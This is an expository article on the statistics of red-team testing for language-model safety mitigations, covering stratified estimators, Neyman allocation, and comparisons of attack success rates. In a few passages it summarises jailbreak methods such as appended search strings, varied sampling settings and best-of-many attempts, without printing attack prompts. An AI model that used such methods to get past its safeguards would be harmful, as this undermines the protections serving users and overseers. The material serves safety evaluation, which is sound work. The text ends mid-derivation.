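# Adaptive sampling of red-team prompts to measure the average effect of a safety mitigation

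## What is estimated when a safety mitigation is tested

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. To red-team a large language model, testers send it prompts written to draw out harmful text, such as instructions for a crime, and record whether the model complies. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on automated safety testing, describes manual red teaming as the traditional and most common method, and as slow, laborious and draining for the people who read the output. Automated tools now write many of the attacks and grade many of the responses, but long attacks and careful grading still cost money, so every red team works within a budget.

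A safety mitigation is a measure meant to make harmful outputs rarer, such as a filter that screens prompts or responses, a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message) or a further round of safety training. To test it, a team sends prompts to the system with and without the mitigation and compares how often each version responds harmfully. The two versions are the arms of the test. A run consists of sending one prompt once to one arm and grading the response as harmful or not. The judge, which does the grading, may be a person, a classifier or another language model.

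Some kinds of prompt succeed far more often than others. Testers therefore sort prompts before the test into groups called strata, by harm category, attack type or predicted risk, and decide how many runs each stratum gets in each arm. They set these numbers in advance under fixed allocation and revise them as results arrive under adaptive allocation. In both cases they aim to estimate the mitigation's effect with as little random error as the budget permits, so they need a definition of the effect that does not depend on the allocation.

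### Two outcomes for every prompt

The standard definition of a treatment effect comes from the potential outcomes framework, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended in the 1970s. Peng Ding's textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), presents it as follows. Each unit in an experiment has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it. For a prompt, Y(1) is the grade of the response with the mitigation and Y(0) is the grade without it, where 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless. The effect on that prompt is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the mitigation prevents a harmful response, 0 if it makes no difference, and +1 if it causes a harmful response.

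Knowing both outcomes for every unit would give the average effect exactly, but an experiment reveals only one outcome per unit. The average effect can still be estimated if chance decides which outcome is observed for each unit. Ding's textbook illustrates this with 500 simulated patients whose true average effect is close to −0.5. A "perfect doctor", who foresees each patient's response and treats only the patients whom the treatment will not hurt, gets a difference between the groups of +2.17. A doctor who flips a coin to decide whom to treat gets −0.55. An engineer who sends the mitigated arm mostly the prompts that the filter was built to catch is also assigning units by their expected response, so the difference between the arms will be equally useless as an estimate of the average effect.

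A tester can send the same prompt to both arms, using a frozen model and a fresh conversation each time so that earlier tests do not affect the result. Medicine cannot do this, because a patient who takes an aspirin today is a different experimental unit from the same patient yesterday, since the headache might have gone away by itself. Testing both arms still only partly recovers the missing outcome, because most deployed models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Each prompt therefore has a probability of harm in each arm, and the average of that probability over the prompts in a stratum is the stratum's harmful-output rate.

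The notation relies on two assumptions. First, the outcome of one run must not depend on which arm the other runs are in. Ding's counterexample is a flu shot, which also protects the recipient's friends. Second, there must be only one version of the treatment. If the developer updates the filter halfway through the test, Y(1) could refer to the outcome under either version.

### The average effect and its estimator

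Suppose there are K strata. Let wₖ be the target weight of stratum k, meaning its share in the population of prompts that the conclusion is about, so that the weights sum to 1. Let pₖ₁ and pₖ₀ be the harmful-output rates in that stratum with and without the mitigation. The average effect is

τ = Σₖ wₖ (pₖ₁ − pₖ₀).

A negative value means that the mitigation helps. Take an invented case with three strata, in which the true rates are known:

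| Stratum | Target weight | Rate without | Rate with | Difference | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.007 |
| Reworded or role-play requests | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.050 |
| Long multi-turn attacks | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.005 |

The last column sums to −0.062. Across the whole population, the harmful-output rate falls from 0.119 to 0.057, which is 62 fewer harmful responses per thousand prompts. About four fifths of this reduction comes from the reworded requests, although they make up only a quarter of the prompts. The multi-turn attacks remain by far the most dangerous stratum but contribute less to the average effect than the plain requests.

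Real testers know none of the six rates. They put nₖ₁ and nₖ₀ runs into stratum k, take the observed shares of harmful responses p̂ₖ₁ and p̂ₖ₀, and combine them with the same weights:

τ̂ = Σₖ wₖ (p̂ₖ₁ − p̂ₖ₀).

The stratified estimator is a weighted sum of the shares observed in each stratum. If the team draws its prompts at random within each stratum, each observed share is correct on average, and so is any weighted sum of them. This holds for any number of runs per stratum, as long as each stratum has at least one, though these numbers affect the variance.

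A run's grade Y is 0 or 1, so Y² equals Y, and both have mean p. The variance of a single run is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, where the outcome is hardest to predict, and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In the invented example, a run of a plain request without the mitigation has variance 0.0196, while a run of a multi-turn attack has variance 0.24, close to the maximum, so its outcome is much harder to predict.

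Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. The square root of the result, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the standard error that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for a yes/no score. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in an evaluation as draws from a much larger unseen population. On that view p(1 − p) already covers two kinds of luck, which prompt the tester happened to draw and which response the model happened to give, provided that every run uses a fresh prompt. The variance of the whole estimator is then

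Var(τ̂) = Σₖ wₖ² [ pₖ₁(1 − pₖ₁)/nₖ₁ + pₖ₀(1 − pₖ₀)/nₖ₀ ].

Sorting prompts into strata improves precision even if the team doesn't optimize how many runs each stratum gets. In the invented example, with 600 runs in each arm and prompts drawn from the population without regard to stratum, the difference between the two arms has a standard error of 0.0163. If the team instead divides each arm's 600 runs among the strata in exact proportion to their target weights, the standard error drops to 0.0142, because the arms can no longer differ by chance in their share of multi-turn attacks. Ding's textbook shows that, for experiments in general, the large-sample gain disappears only when the strata are unrelated to the outcome. Ding also warns against making the strata too fine, since each one needs enough runs of its own.

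### Why the weights have to come first

A team can allocate its runs out of proportion to the target weights. This changes the precision of the estimate but not the quantity estimated, provided the team applies the original weights when it combines the strata. The table shows three ways to allocate 600 runs per arm in the invented example, with the results expected on average.

| Runs per arm: plain / reworded / multi-turn | Raw difference between arms | Weighted difference | Standard error of the weighted difference |
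|---|---|---|---|
| 420 / 150 / 30 | −0.062 | −0.062 | 0.0142 |
| 200 / 200 / 200 | −0.103 | −0.062 | 0.0131 |
| 100 / 100 / 400 | −0.102 | −0.062 | 0.0183 |

The raw difference, which ignores strata and simply compares the share of harmful responses in each arm, moves with the division of the budget. A team that reported −0.103 would be describing a population in which a third of all prompts are long multi-turn attacks, and no such population was ever of interest. The weighted difference stays put. Its standard error varies, and the pattern is not what intuition suggests: equal thirds beat the proportional split slightly, while pouring runs into the most dangerous stratum makes the estimate worse than either. (The best division follows from a formula that uses both the weights and the variances.)

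If the arms differ in their mix of prompts, the overall comparison can make a helpful mitigation look harmful. Ding retells the textbook example of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 93% of cases with small stones and 73% of cases with large ones, against 87% and 69% for a less invasive puncture. Overall, however, surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and the puncture in 83%, because doctors had used surgery more often for large stones. The same reversal can easily occur in red teaming. Suppose that testers want to probe a new filter, so they give the mitigated arm 20% plain requests, 30% reworded ones and 50% multi-turn attacks, while the other arm receives ordinary traffic. The harmful-output rate is then 0.282 in the mitigated arm and 0.119 in the other, so the filter appears to have more than doubled the rate even though it helps in every stratum. Computing the difference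 within each stratum and then taking a weighted average avoids this error.

The weights must be fixed before the results are known because they strongly affect the estimate. With the same six rates as in the example, weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an average effect of −0.024, while weights of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 give −0.148. Both are valid estimates, but of different quantities. A developer who chooses the weights after seeing the data can make the reported effect much larger or smaller without changing any grades.

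### When two success rates can be compared

Red-team reports usually state an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of these rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them, including that a mitigation made a system safer.

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. The comparison is indisputable as a description of the people in the trial. Anyone who calls the new treatment better, however, is treating the two percentages as estimates of survival in a wider population and assuming that three-year survival is a sensible test of "better". No doctor would compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival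 on the other, however many patients had enrolled. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-team studies commonly make this kind of mismatched comparison.

Their remedy is a probabilistic threat model with three components. The success criteria determine whether a response to a given prompt counts as undesirable. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests from which the test prompts are supposed to come. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker may develop attacks on the target system or only on another model. Once the team adds a rule for combining repeated attempts at the same goal, the threat model defines a probability, which the attack success rate estimates. In an actual test, a judge approximates the success criteria and a finite list of prompts approximates the goal distribution.

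A comparison of two rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure those probabilities (measurement validity).

The paper's main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to grant requests it would otherwise refuse. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a string of characters to append to the prompt, and Generation Exploitation varies the settings under which the model samples its words. The reported success rates were 0.31 and 0.89. But the experimenters generated one response per prompt for the first method and took the best of 392 for the second, with eight responses under each of 49 settings. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts with probability 0.98. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the second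 method on two Llama 2 models, the success rate of a single attempt stayed near 0.2 under almost all the settings. They also sent another study's 160 harmful prompts, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each with highly random sampling, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had reached 88%, as scored by a somewhat different judge. These models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that samples its responses randomly.

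The measured effect of a mitigation also depends on how many attempts are counted per prompt. Suppose that every prompt in the invented example has exactly the rate of its stratum, and count a prompt as harmful if any of 50 attempts succeeds. Reworded requests now succeed almost always in both arms, so that stratum, which accounted for most of the benefit, now accounts for almost none. The difference for plain requests grows from −0.01 to −0.24, because the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is 0.64 without the mitigation and 0.40 with it. The average effect becomes about −0.17 and comes almost entirely from plain requests. Either measure can be appropriate, since a patient attacker with a script cares about the best of 50 attempts, while a developer worried about ordinary misuse cares about the single attempt, which is what a harmful-output rate per run measures.

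Validity also fails for more mundane reasons, such as test prompts that ask for something the policy allows. The 160 prompts just mentioned were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, but they included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that complying with the ten "political activities" prompts would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not in two. A mitigation has not failed when it lets a model give an answer that the policy allows. Graders also disagree about what is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines how evaluators, classifiers and moderation schemes define harmfulness, and warns that the inconsistency undermines comparisons between safety defences.

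A test with two arms has an advantage over comparisons between papers because one team controls both arms. The team can make the comparison coherent with little extra effort by using the same goals, success criteria and number of attempts in each arm. This does not ensure that the measurements are valid or that the goal distribution is defensible.

### Where strata and weights come from

Target weights are a coarse description of the threat model's goal distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss one way to ground them when they ask whether a system's success rates for, say, crime and adult content can be compared. When dataset builders make up prompts by rules of thumb, the prompts in one category may be much harder than those in the other. If the prompts instead follow the harmful requests that real users send to a deployed system, the rates can be compared as measures of how often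 the system misbehaves in each area under typical use. This suggests taking the weights for a mitigation test from logged traffic where logs exist. A team preparing for attacks that have not happened yet has no such logs and must justify its weights by argument.

Many teams inherit their strata from existing datasets. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners who built on datasets such as AdvBench or BeaverTails adopted those datasets' harm categories, of which BeaverTails has 14. One participant defined 22 categories before starting. Inherited strata can work well for reducing variance, but a problem arises when the number of prompts a dataset happens to hold in each category becomes that category's target weight by default.

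Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025) used the usual fixed design in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*. They drew on SALAD-Bench, a collection of 21,000 harmful questions in six categories, and gave each category a share of the sample equal to its share of the collection: nₕ = Nₕ · n/N, where Nₕ is the number of questions in category h, N the total, and n the sample size of 200 prompts per type of attack. Proportional allocation is a reasonable default because it requires no guess about the rates, and the raw success rate is correctly weighted if the collection is the population of interest. But it ignores how much outcomes vary within each category, and the allocation doesn't change in response to earlier results. Small groups can also end up with very little data. Downey-Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis by harm category rested on only seven prompts per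 category. The rates they publish for that analysis are multiples of 3.57 percentage points, or one response in 28, and the highest, 21.42%, would have a standard error of nearly 8 points even if all 28 responses were independent.

A conclusion can also concern either the prompts in the test or the wider population they came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because they must account for chance in which questions entered the benchmark. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy,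 as NIST notes in its announcement, *New Report*. The average effect τ, like generalized accuracy, concerns the wider population, because a developer wants to know what the filter will do to next month's prompts, and the test prompts are only a sample.

### Three working assumptions

The formulas above rely on three simplifications, and ordinary red-team work violates all of them.

One assumption is that runs are independent, so each new grade adds a full unit of information. Sending the same prompt several times, or five paraphrases of it, breaks this assumption, and Miller points out that the usual standard error is then wrong. The problem seems widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing found the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations to be 40 to 60% too small.

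Another assumption is that grades are correct and immediate. If a judge errs more often on one arm than on the other, two equally safe systems can appear to differ in safety. If a grade takes a week to arrive, it cannot be used to decide the next day's allocation.

The last assumption is that people do not change their prompts in response to the mitigation. The example treats the rates and weights as fixed, but real attackers who find that role-play no longer works will try something else, so a mitigation that reduces the number of prompts in one stratum may increase the number in another.

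## How to divide a fixed budget among strata and arms

The stratified estimator is correct on average however the team divides its runs, so the team can choose the division that gives the most precise estimate. That division is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in a 1934 paper on sample surveys and which applies almost unchanged to a two-arm test. It requires the standard deviation of the outcomes in every stratum and arm. No red team knows these numbers before it starts, and learning them during the test is a separate problem. Calculating the allocation as if they were known is still useful because it shows the most precision any practical method can gain.

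### Deriving Neyman's rule

Suppose the team can afford n runs in total. Write sₖ₁ for √(pₖ₁(1 − pₖ₁)), the standard deviation of a single run in stratum k with the mitigation, and sₖ₀ for the same quantity without it. The variance formula from the previous section then becomes

Var(τ̂) = Σₖ wₖ² (sₖ₁²/nₖ₁ + sₖ₀²/nₖ₀).

Call each combination of a stratum and an arm a cell, so that three strata make six cells. A cell with weight w, standard deviation s and m runs adds (ws)²/m to the variance. One more run there lowers this contribution by (ws)²/m − (ws)²/(m + 1), which is close to (ws/m)² unless m is very small. Whenever ws/m differs between two cells, the team can lower the total variance by moving a run into the cell where the ratio is larger. No such move remains once the ratio is the same everywhere, which happens when the runs in each cell are proportional to ws:

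nₖ₁ = n · wₖsₖ₁/S and nₖ₀ = n · wₖsₖ₀/S, where S = Σₖ wₖ(sₖ₁ + sₖ₀).

With these numbers each cell contributes ws · S/n to the variance, and the contributions add up to S²/n.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality confirms that this is the minimum. For any division at all, the sum of (ws)²/m over the cells, multiplied by the sum of m, is at least the square of the sum of ws. The sum of m is n and the sum of ws is S, so the variance can never fall below S²/n. (Real run counts are whole numbers, so rounding adds a little.)

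The harmful-output rate affects the allocation only through the standard deviation. If the model fails 5% of the time in one stratum and 95% of the time in another of equal weight, both strata get the same number of runs, because their outcomes are equally easy to predict.

*TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on how to allocate a limited number of evaluation labels, gives the classical rule for a single arm, which makes each stratum's sample proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, applies the same idea to individual test questions. It treats each question as an equally weighted stratum and queries it in proportion to how much the model's performance varies when testers perturb the question.

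The other extreme is one stratum with two arms. *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (Zhao, 2023) gives the solution for this case. The treated arm gets s₁/(s₁ + s₀) of the subjects, where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome in the treated and control arms, and the variance is (s₁ + s₀)²/n. Zhao also proves that an equal split at most doubles this minimum variance, and doubles it only when one arm has no variation. The equal split has the best worst case of any split a team could fix in advance without knowing the standard deviations.

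### The three-stratum example

In the invented example from the previous section, S is 0.4067. A budget of 1,200 runs then divides as follows.

| Stratum | Target weight | Standard deviation without / with | Runs without / with | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.70 | 0.140 / 0.099 | 289 / 206 | 41% |
| Reworded or role-play requests | 0.25 | 0.458 / 0.300 | 338 / 221 | 47% |
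| Long multi-turn attacks | 0.05 | 0.490 / 0.500 | 72 / 74 | 12% |

The standard error of the average effect drops from 0.0142 under the proportional split to 0.0117. Matching that precision with the proportional split would take about 1,740 runs.

The rule changes how runs are divided among both strata and arms, and one of these changes affects the variance much more than the other. In the next table, "proportional" means that each stratum's share of the runs equals its target weight. The variance of the estimate is the third column divided by n.

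| Division among strata | Division between arms | Variance × n | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Equal | 0.2403 | – |
| Proportional | Neyman | 0.2329 | 3% |
| Neyman | Equal | 0.1707 | 29% |
| Neyman | Neyman | 0.1654 | 31% |

For the third row, where the arms must stay equal, the best share for a stratum is proportional to wₖ√(sₖ₁² + sₖ₀²). Nearly all of the gain comes from reallocating runs among the strata. The proportional split assigns 840 of the 1,200 runs to plain requests, which the model refuses at least 98% of the time in either arm, so most of those runs only confirm the expected refusal. Neyman allocation moves about 345 of them to other strata.

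The arm split matters little here because a moderate change in the rate hardly changes the standard deviation. Cutting the rate on reworded requests from 0.30 to 0.10 is a large effect by most standards, yet an equal split in that stratum gives only 4% more variance than the best split. Zhao reports a comparison of two advertising strategies on a social media site in which one arm's standard deviation was about half the other's. Even in that case, by the formula above, an equal split would give only about 12% more variance than the best split.

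There are similar results for statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference, when outcomes are yes/no. *Optimal allocation to maximize the power of two-sample tests for binary response* (Azriel, Mandel and Rinott, 2012) showed that Neyman allocation approaches an equal split between arms as the two success rates approach each other. An earlier version, *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011), concluded that an equal split is optimal or close to optimal for power, and noted that it doesn't require estimating unknown rates.

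This advice is weaker for a mitigation that works very well. With yes/no grades, the standard deviation approaches zero as the rate does, which brings the experiment closer to Zhao's worst case. Suppose the mitigation in the example removed nine tenths of the harmful outputs in every stratum. Optimising only the arms would then save 17%, optimising only the strata 29%, and doing both 42%. Unequal variances between arms are less common in economics. *Fine Stratification of Survey Experiments* (Cytrynbaum, 2021) cites a survey of ten recent economics trials in which the treated and untreated variances were about equal for the vast majority of outcomes, and infers that an equal split will often be nearly optimal. The variance of a yes/no grade is always determined by its mean, which presumably wasn't true of most of those outcomes.

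### How large the gain is on a real model

The example was built to have sharp contrasts between strata. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, measured the gain on real models, though for accuracy on benchmark questions and with a single arm. They had a small model answer every question ten times, then sorted the questions into five strata by how much each question's answers differed in meaning, and used a limited number of labels on the answers of a larger model. They compared several ways of dividing the labels among strata on a 3,000-question benchmark, repeating each 3,000 times, with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model as the guide and a 9-billion-parameter one as the target. The figures below are mean squared errors averaged over five label budgets, as a percentage of the error from sampling without strata.

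| Division of labels among strata | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Proportional to stratum size | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Neyman, with standard deviations guessed from the small model | 83.7% |
| Neyman, with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

Stratifying saves about 9%, and the ideal division saves about another 9% of what remains. These savings are much smaller than in the invented example. The individual figures are also noisy. With a budget of 100 labels, the guessed allocation beat the true one by five points, which can only be due to chance and rounding if the true allocation is optimal. Across four benchmarks, Liu and colleagues needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than plain random sampling to reach the same error.

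Their guessed rule worked even though it was crude. It adds 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation so that no stratum is nearly empty. A yes/no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the rule can never sample one stratum more than 1.67 times as heavily as another. The loss was small because variance changes slowly near its minimum. If the ideal share of a stratum is ρ* and the team uses ρ instead, the variance rises by a fraction equal to the sum over strata of (ρ − ρ*)²/ρ, provided that the arms are split optimally. In the three-stratum example, round shares of 40%, 50% and 10% raise the variance by less than 1%, while shares of 40%, 40% and 20% raise it by 4%. A team therefore needs only a rough idea of the standard deviations, as long as it does not sample a stratum that matters too lightly, because the increase in variance grows without limit as ρ approaches zero.

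### When runs differ in cost

A multi-turn attack takes many calls to the model and leaves a long transcript to grade, so it may cost several times as much as a plain request. The marginal argument still works if the team counts the reduction in variance per dollar. One more run in a cell with cost c per run buys a reduction of about (ws/m)²/c per dollar, and setting this equal in all cells gives

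m proportional to ws/√c.

The smallest variance under a total budget C is then (Σ ws√c)²/C, with the sum over all cells. Cytrynbaum derives the corresponding rule for experiments on people, in which the cost may depend on where a person lives. The rule makes the chance of sampling someone proportional to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the cost.

Suppose a multi-turn run costs nine times as much as any other run, and the budget would cover 1,200 of the cheaper runs. The rule gives about 398 runs to plain requests, 450 to reworded ones and 39 to multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn attacks are 4% of the runs but use 29% of the budget. A team that ignored the costs and kept the Neyman shares of 41%, 47% and 12% would get 28% more variance for the same money, which is barely better than the proportional split.

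Costs are also easier to learn than variances, since a team can find them on its bills. Cytrynbaum simulated nine published economics experiments using assumed costs, because the original papers did not report them. A rule that used only the costs, treating all variances as equal, gave a smaller standard deviation than representative stratified sampling in seven of the nine and a slightly larger one in the other two.

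The formula can assign a group more runs than it has prompts. In the equal-cost example, it assigns 146 runs to multi-turn attacks, but a team may have written only 100 such prompts. Cytrynbaum's fix is to use every available unit in such a group, subtract their cost from the budget, and apply the formula again to the remaining groups. In the example, this gives 100 multi-turn runs, 516 plain ones and 584 reworded ones, and raises the variance by only 2%. A team could also send some of the 100 prompts more than once, but repeated prompts need a different variance formula.

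### The efficiency bound when testers choose the prompts

Strata describe prompts only coarsely. Testers may also know a prompt's length, language or risk score from a classifier, and they could use all of these to set the probability of choosing it. Kato, Oga and colleagues (2024) solve this general problem in *Active Adaptive Experimental Design for Treatment Effect Estimation with Covariate Choice*. Earlier work on adaptive experiments mostly took subjects as they came and optimised only their assignment to arms, whereas Kato and colleagues also let the experimenter choose which subjects to sample. They give the example of a clinical trial that recruits more elderly people with high blood pressure than healthy young people, because outcomes may vary more in the first group.

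Let x stand for everything the testers know about a prompt before running it. The answer depends on five functions of x:

- q(x) is the target density, meaning how common such prompts are in the population that the conclusion is about.
- r(x) is the sampling density, meaning how common they are in the test.
- e(x) is the share of such prompts that go to the mitigated arm.
- s₁(x) and s₀(x) are the standard deviations of the grade for such prompts with and without the mitigation.

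Kato and colleagues prove that the semiparametric efficiency bound is

V(e, r) = E_q[ ( s₁(x)²/e(x) + s₀(x)²/(1 − e(x)) ) · q(x)/r(x) ],

where E_q is the average over the target population. In a large test with n runs, no regular estimator has a variance below V/n, even if it uses a flexible model of how the harmful-output rate depends on x. ("Regular" excludes estimators that do well only when the truth happens to equal some value built into them.) The factor q/r is the price of sampling a kind of prompt less often than it occurs in the population, since each such run must then stand for more prompts.

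If x records only the stratum, q(x) becomes the target weight wₖ and r(x) becomes the stratum's share of the runs. The bound then equals n times the variance of the stratified estimator. So for a given division of the budget, no regular estimator is more precise than the weighted difference of observed shares, unless the testers have more information about the prompts.

To minimise the bound, take the arms first. For a given x, the bracket is smallest when

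e*(x) = s₁(x)/(s₁(x) + s₀(x)),

and its value is then (s₁(x) + s₀(x))². This is Zhao's two-arm solution, applied separately to each kind of prompt. With the arms settled, the best sampling density is

r*(x) = q(x) · (s₁(x) + s₀(x)) / E_q[s₁(x) + s₀(x)].

The denominator only makes the density integrate to 1. A kind of prompt deserves more of the test than its share of the population if its two standard deviations add up to more than the average. The minimised bound is

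V* = (E_q[s₁(x) + s₀(x)])²,

which for strata is S², the value that Neyman allocation attains.

Kato and colleagues then use Jensen's inequality to show when choosing the prompts helps. The bound is E_q[(s₁ + s₀)²] if a team samples prompts at their natural frequency and optimises only the arms, and (E_q[s₁ + s₀])² if it also chooses the prompts. The second bound is never larger, and the difference is the variance of s₁ + s₀ across the target population, so choosing the prompts helps when this sum varies. In the example, the variance is 0.0675, and the bound falls from 0.2329 to 0.1654. Moving from an equal split between the arms to the best one lowers the bound by E_q[(s₁ − s₀)²], which is 0.0074 in the example.

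The bound assumes that the team knows the target density exactly, but Kato and colleagues' proof also covers a team that knows it only from a sample of prompts. The variance of the estimate then increases by the variance of the effect across the population divided by the size of that sample. In the example, the effects of −0.01, −0.20 and −0.10 have a variance of 0.0067. If the team had taken its weights from 1,000 logged prompts, the variance of its estimate under Neyman allocation would be about 5% higher. Nobody has to run or grade logged prompts for this purpose, so a team can usually use enough of them to make this term negligible.

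### When the gain vanishes

When s₁ + s₀ is the same in every stratum, the Jensen gap is zero and proportional sampling is optimal. If s₁ also equals s₀ within each stratum, equal arms are optimal too, and the naive design cannot be improved. *Balancing Covariates in Survey Experiments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the arms for stratified experiments that sample from a finite population.

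Red-team data can come close to this case even when success rates differ widely among strata. The standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) changes little in the middle of its range, rising from 0.4 at a rate of 0.2 to 0.5 at a rate of 0.5, then falling back to 0.4 at a rate of 0.8. If every rate in both arms lies between 0.2 and 0.8, optimizing the split among strata reduces the variance by at most 1.2% compared with the proportional split, whatever the stratum weights. A team whose attacks succeed 25% of the time in one category and 75% in another can therefore keep the proportional split.

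The savings come from the contrast between strata with success rates near 0 or 1 and strata with rates in the middle, such as the plain and reworded requests in the example. Testers can create this contrast by sorting prompts into strata by predicted risk. A stratum that mixes attacks unlikely to work with more promising ones has a middling rate, which hides a difference the allocation could have used. Sorting into more strata helps only up to a point. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the average error with five strata was 83.7% of the error without stratification, compared with 88.5% for two strata and 85.5% for eight.

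### Other aims, other divisions

The rules so far apply to the absolute difference in harmful-output rates, but a developer may prefer to report a relative reduction. In the example, the overall rate falls from 0.119 to 0.057, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.48 and the relative reduction is 52%. *Quantifying Treatment Effects* (2024) derives the large-sample variance of such a ratio, in which each arm's variance is divided by the square of its mean. The corresponding rule for strata gives each cell runs in proportion to ws divided by its arm's overall rate. An error of 0.01 is about twice as large relative to a rate of 0.057 as to a rate of 0.119, so the mitigated arm's share of the runs rises from 42% to 60%. The shares of the strata change by no more than about a percentage point.

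A team may also want to test a specific claim, such as that the mitigation at least halves the rate. *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018) tests hypotheses of this form by comparing one arm's mean with a fixed multiple of the other's. Here the multiple is one half, so the unmitigated arm's standard deviation is also multiplied by one half when dividing the runs, and the mitigated arm gets 59% of them in the example. A team that wants to report both the difference and the ratio can split the runs equally between the arms. Compared with the best split for each measure, this raises the variance by 3% for the difference and 4% for the ratio, provided that the team divides each arm's runs among the strata by Neyman's rule.

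The aim may instead be a separate effect for each stratum. Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Target-Weighted Neyman Allocation*, minimise the squared errors of the separate estimates, averaged with the target weights. A stratum's weight multiplies its squared error once in this criterion, whereas in the variance of the average effect the weight is squared. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument then gives

nₖ proportional to √wₖ (sₖ₁ + sₖ₀),

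with the same division between arms as before. The square root favours small strata. In the toy case that Dang and colleagues use, one group makes up 80% of the population with a standard deviation of 1 in each arm, and the other makes up 20% with a standard deviation of 4. For the average effect each group would get half the runs. For the separate effects the small, noisy group gets two thirds.

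In the three-stratum example the shares become 25%, 47% and 28%, so multi-turn attacks get more than twice as many runs as before. With 1,200 runs, the standard error of the mitigation's estimated effect on these attacks falls from 0.082 to 0.054. The true effect is −0.10, so even the better design would leave some doubt about whether the mitigation helps against them. The variance of the estimated average effect rises by 19% but stays well below that of the proportional split, so a team that cares about both aims could reasonably choose the target-weighted shares.

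Dang and colleagues tested their rule in simulations with five groups, estimating the standard deviations from a pilot. When the most common groups were the most variable, the rule's error was 31% lower than with equal numbers in every cell. When the most common groups were the least variable, the rule did about as well as equal numbers, while sampling in proportion to the target weights raised the error by 60%. These gains depended on a large pilot, and with a small one, simpler rules sometimes had lower error.

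The prompts a team has on hand seldom match the target population. Suppose the collection consists of 20% plain requests, 30% reworded ones and 50% multi-turn attacks. Drawing from it at random, with equal arms and the correct target weights in the estimator, gives a variance of 0.2745/n, 66% above the optimum. Neyman's rule and the target-weighted rule don't use the composition of the collection, so a team using either rule can ignore it as long as no stratum runs out of prompts.

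If the target weights are in doubt, the team can plan for the worst case. Dang and colleagues show that with no information about the weights, the safest division is proportional to (sₖ₁ + sₖ₀)², which gives every stratum's effect the same standard error. In the example, this would put 61% of the runs into multi-turn attacks and under 4% into plain requests. A team with even a rough idea of the traffic would do better to use it. When Dang and colleagues fed their rule increasingly wrong weights, the error rose only from 68% to 73% of the error under equal allocation, and the 73% was for weights that carried no information.

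These rules all assume that the collection and the target population differ only in their mix of strata. If the role-play prompts in a public dataset are cruder than those real users write, the harmful-output rate measured in that stratum is wrong for the target population, and dividing the budget differently will not correct it.

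## Sending the same prompt more than once

The allocation formulas so far assume that every run uses a new prompt, but red teams often reuse prompts. They send one prompt to both versions of the system, sample several responses to it, paraphrase it and keep it for the next release. Sending a prompt to both versions usually makes the estimated effect more precise for the same number of runs, but repeating it on one version adds less information than running the same number of different prompts. If the developers used the prompt to build the mitigation, the estimate may be biased, and more runs won't remove that bias.

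### The same prompt in both arms

When a red team sends every prompt to both arms, each prompt yields a difference D = Y(1) − Y(0), and the average difference within a stratum estimates the effect in that stratum. In this paired design the arms always get equal numbers of runs, so the team only has to divide the budget among strata.

Within one stratum, let s₁ and s₀ be the standard deviations of a grade with and without the mitigation, and let φ be the correlation between the two grades of the same prompt. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

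Var(D) = s₁² + s₀² − 2φs₁s₀.

A budget of n runs buys n/2 pairs, so the paired estimate has variance 2(s₁² + s₀² − 2φs₁s₀)/n. With separate prompts in each arm, the best split gives (s₁ + s₀)²/n. The second expression minus the first is [4φs₁s₀ − (s₁ − s₀)²]/n, so pairing is better when

φ > (s₁ − s₀)²/(4s₁s₀).

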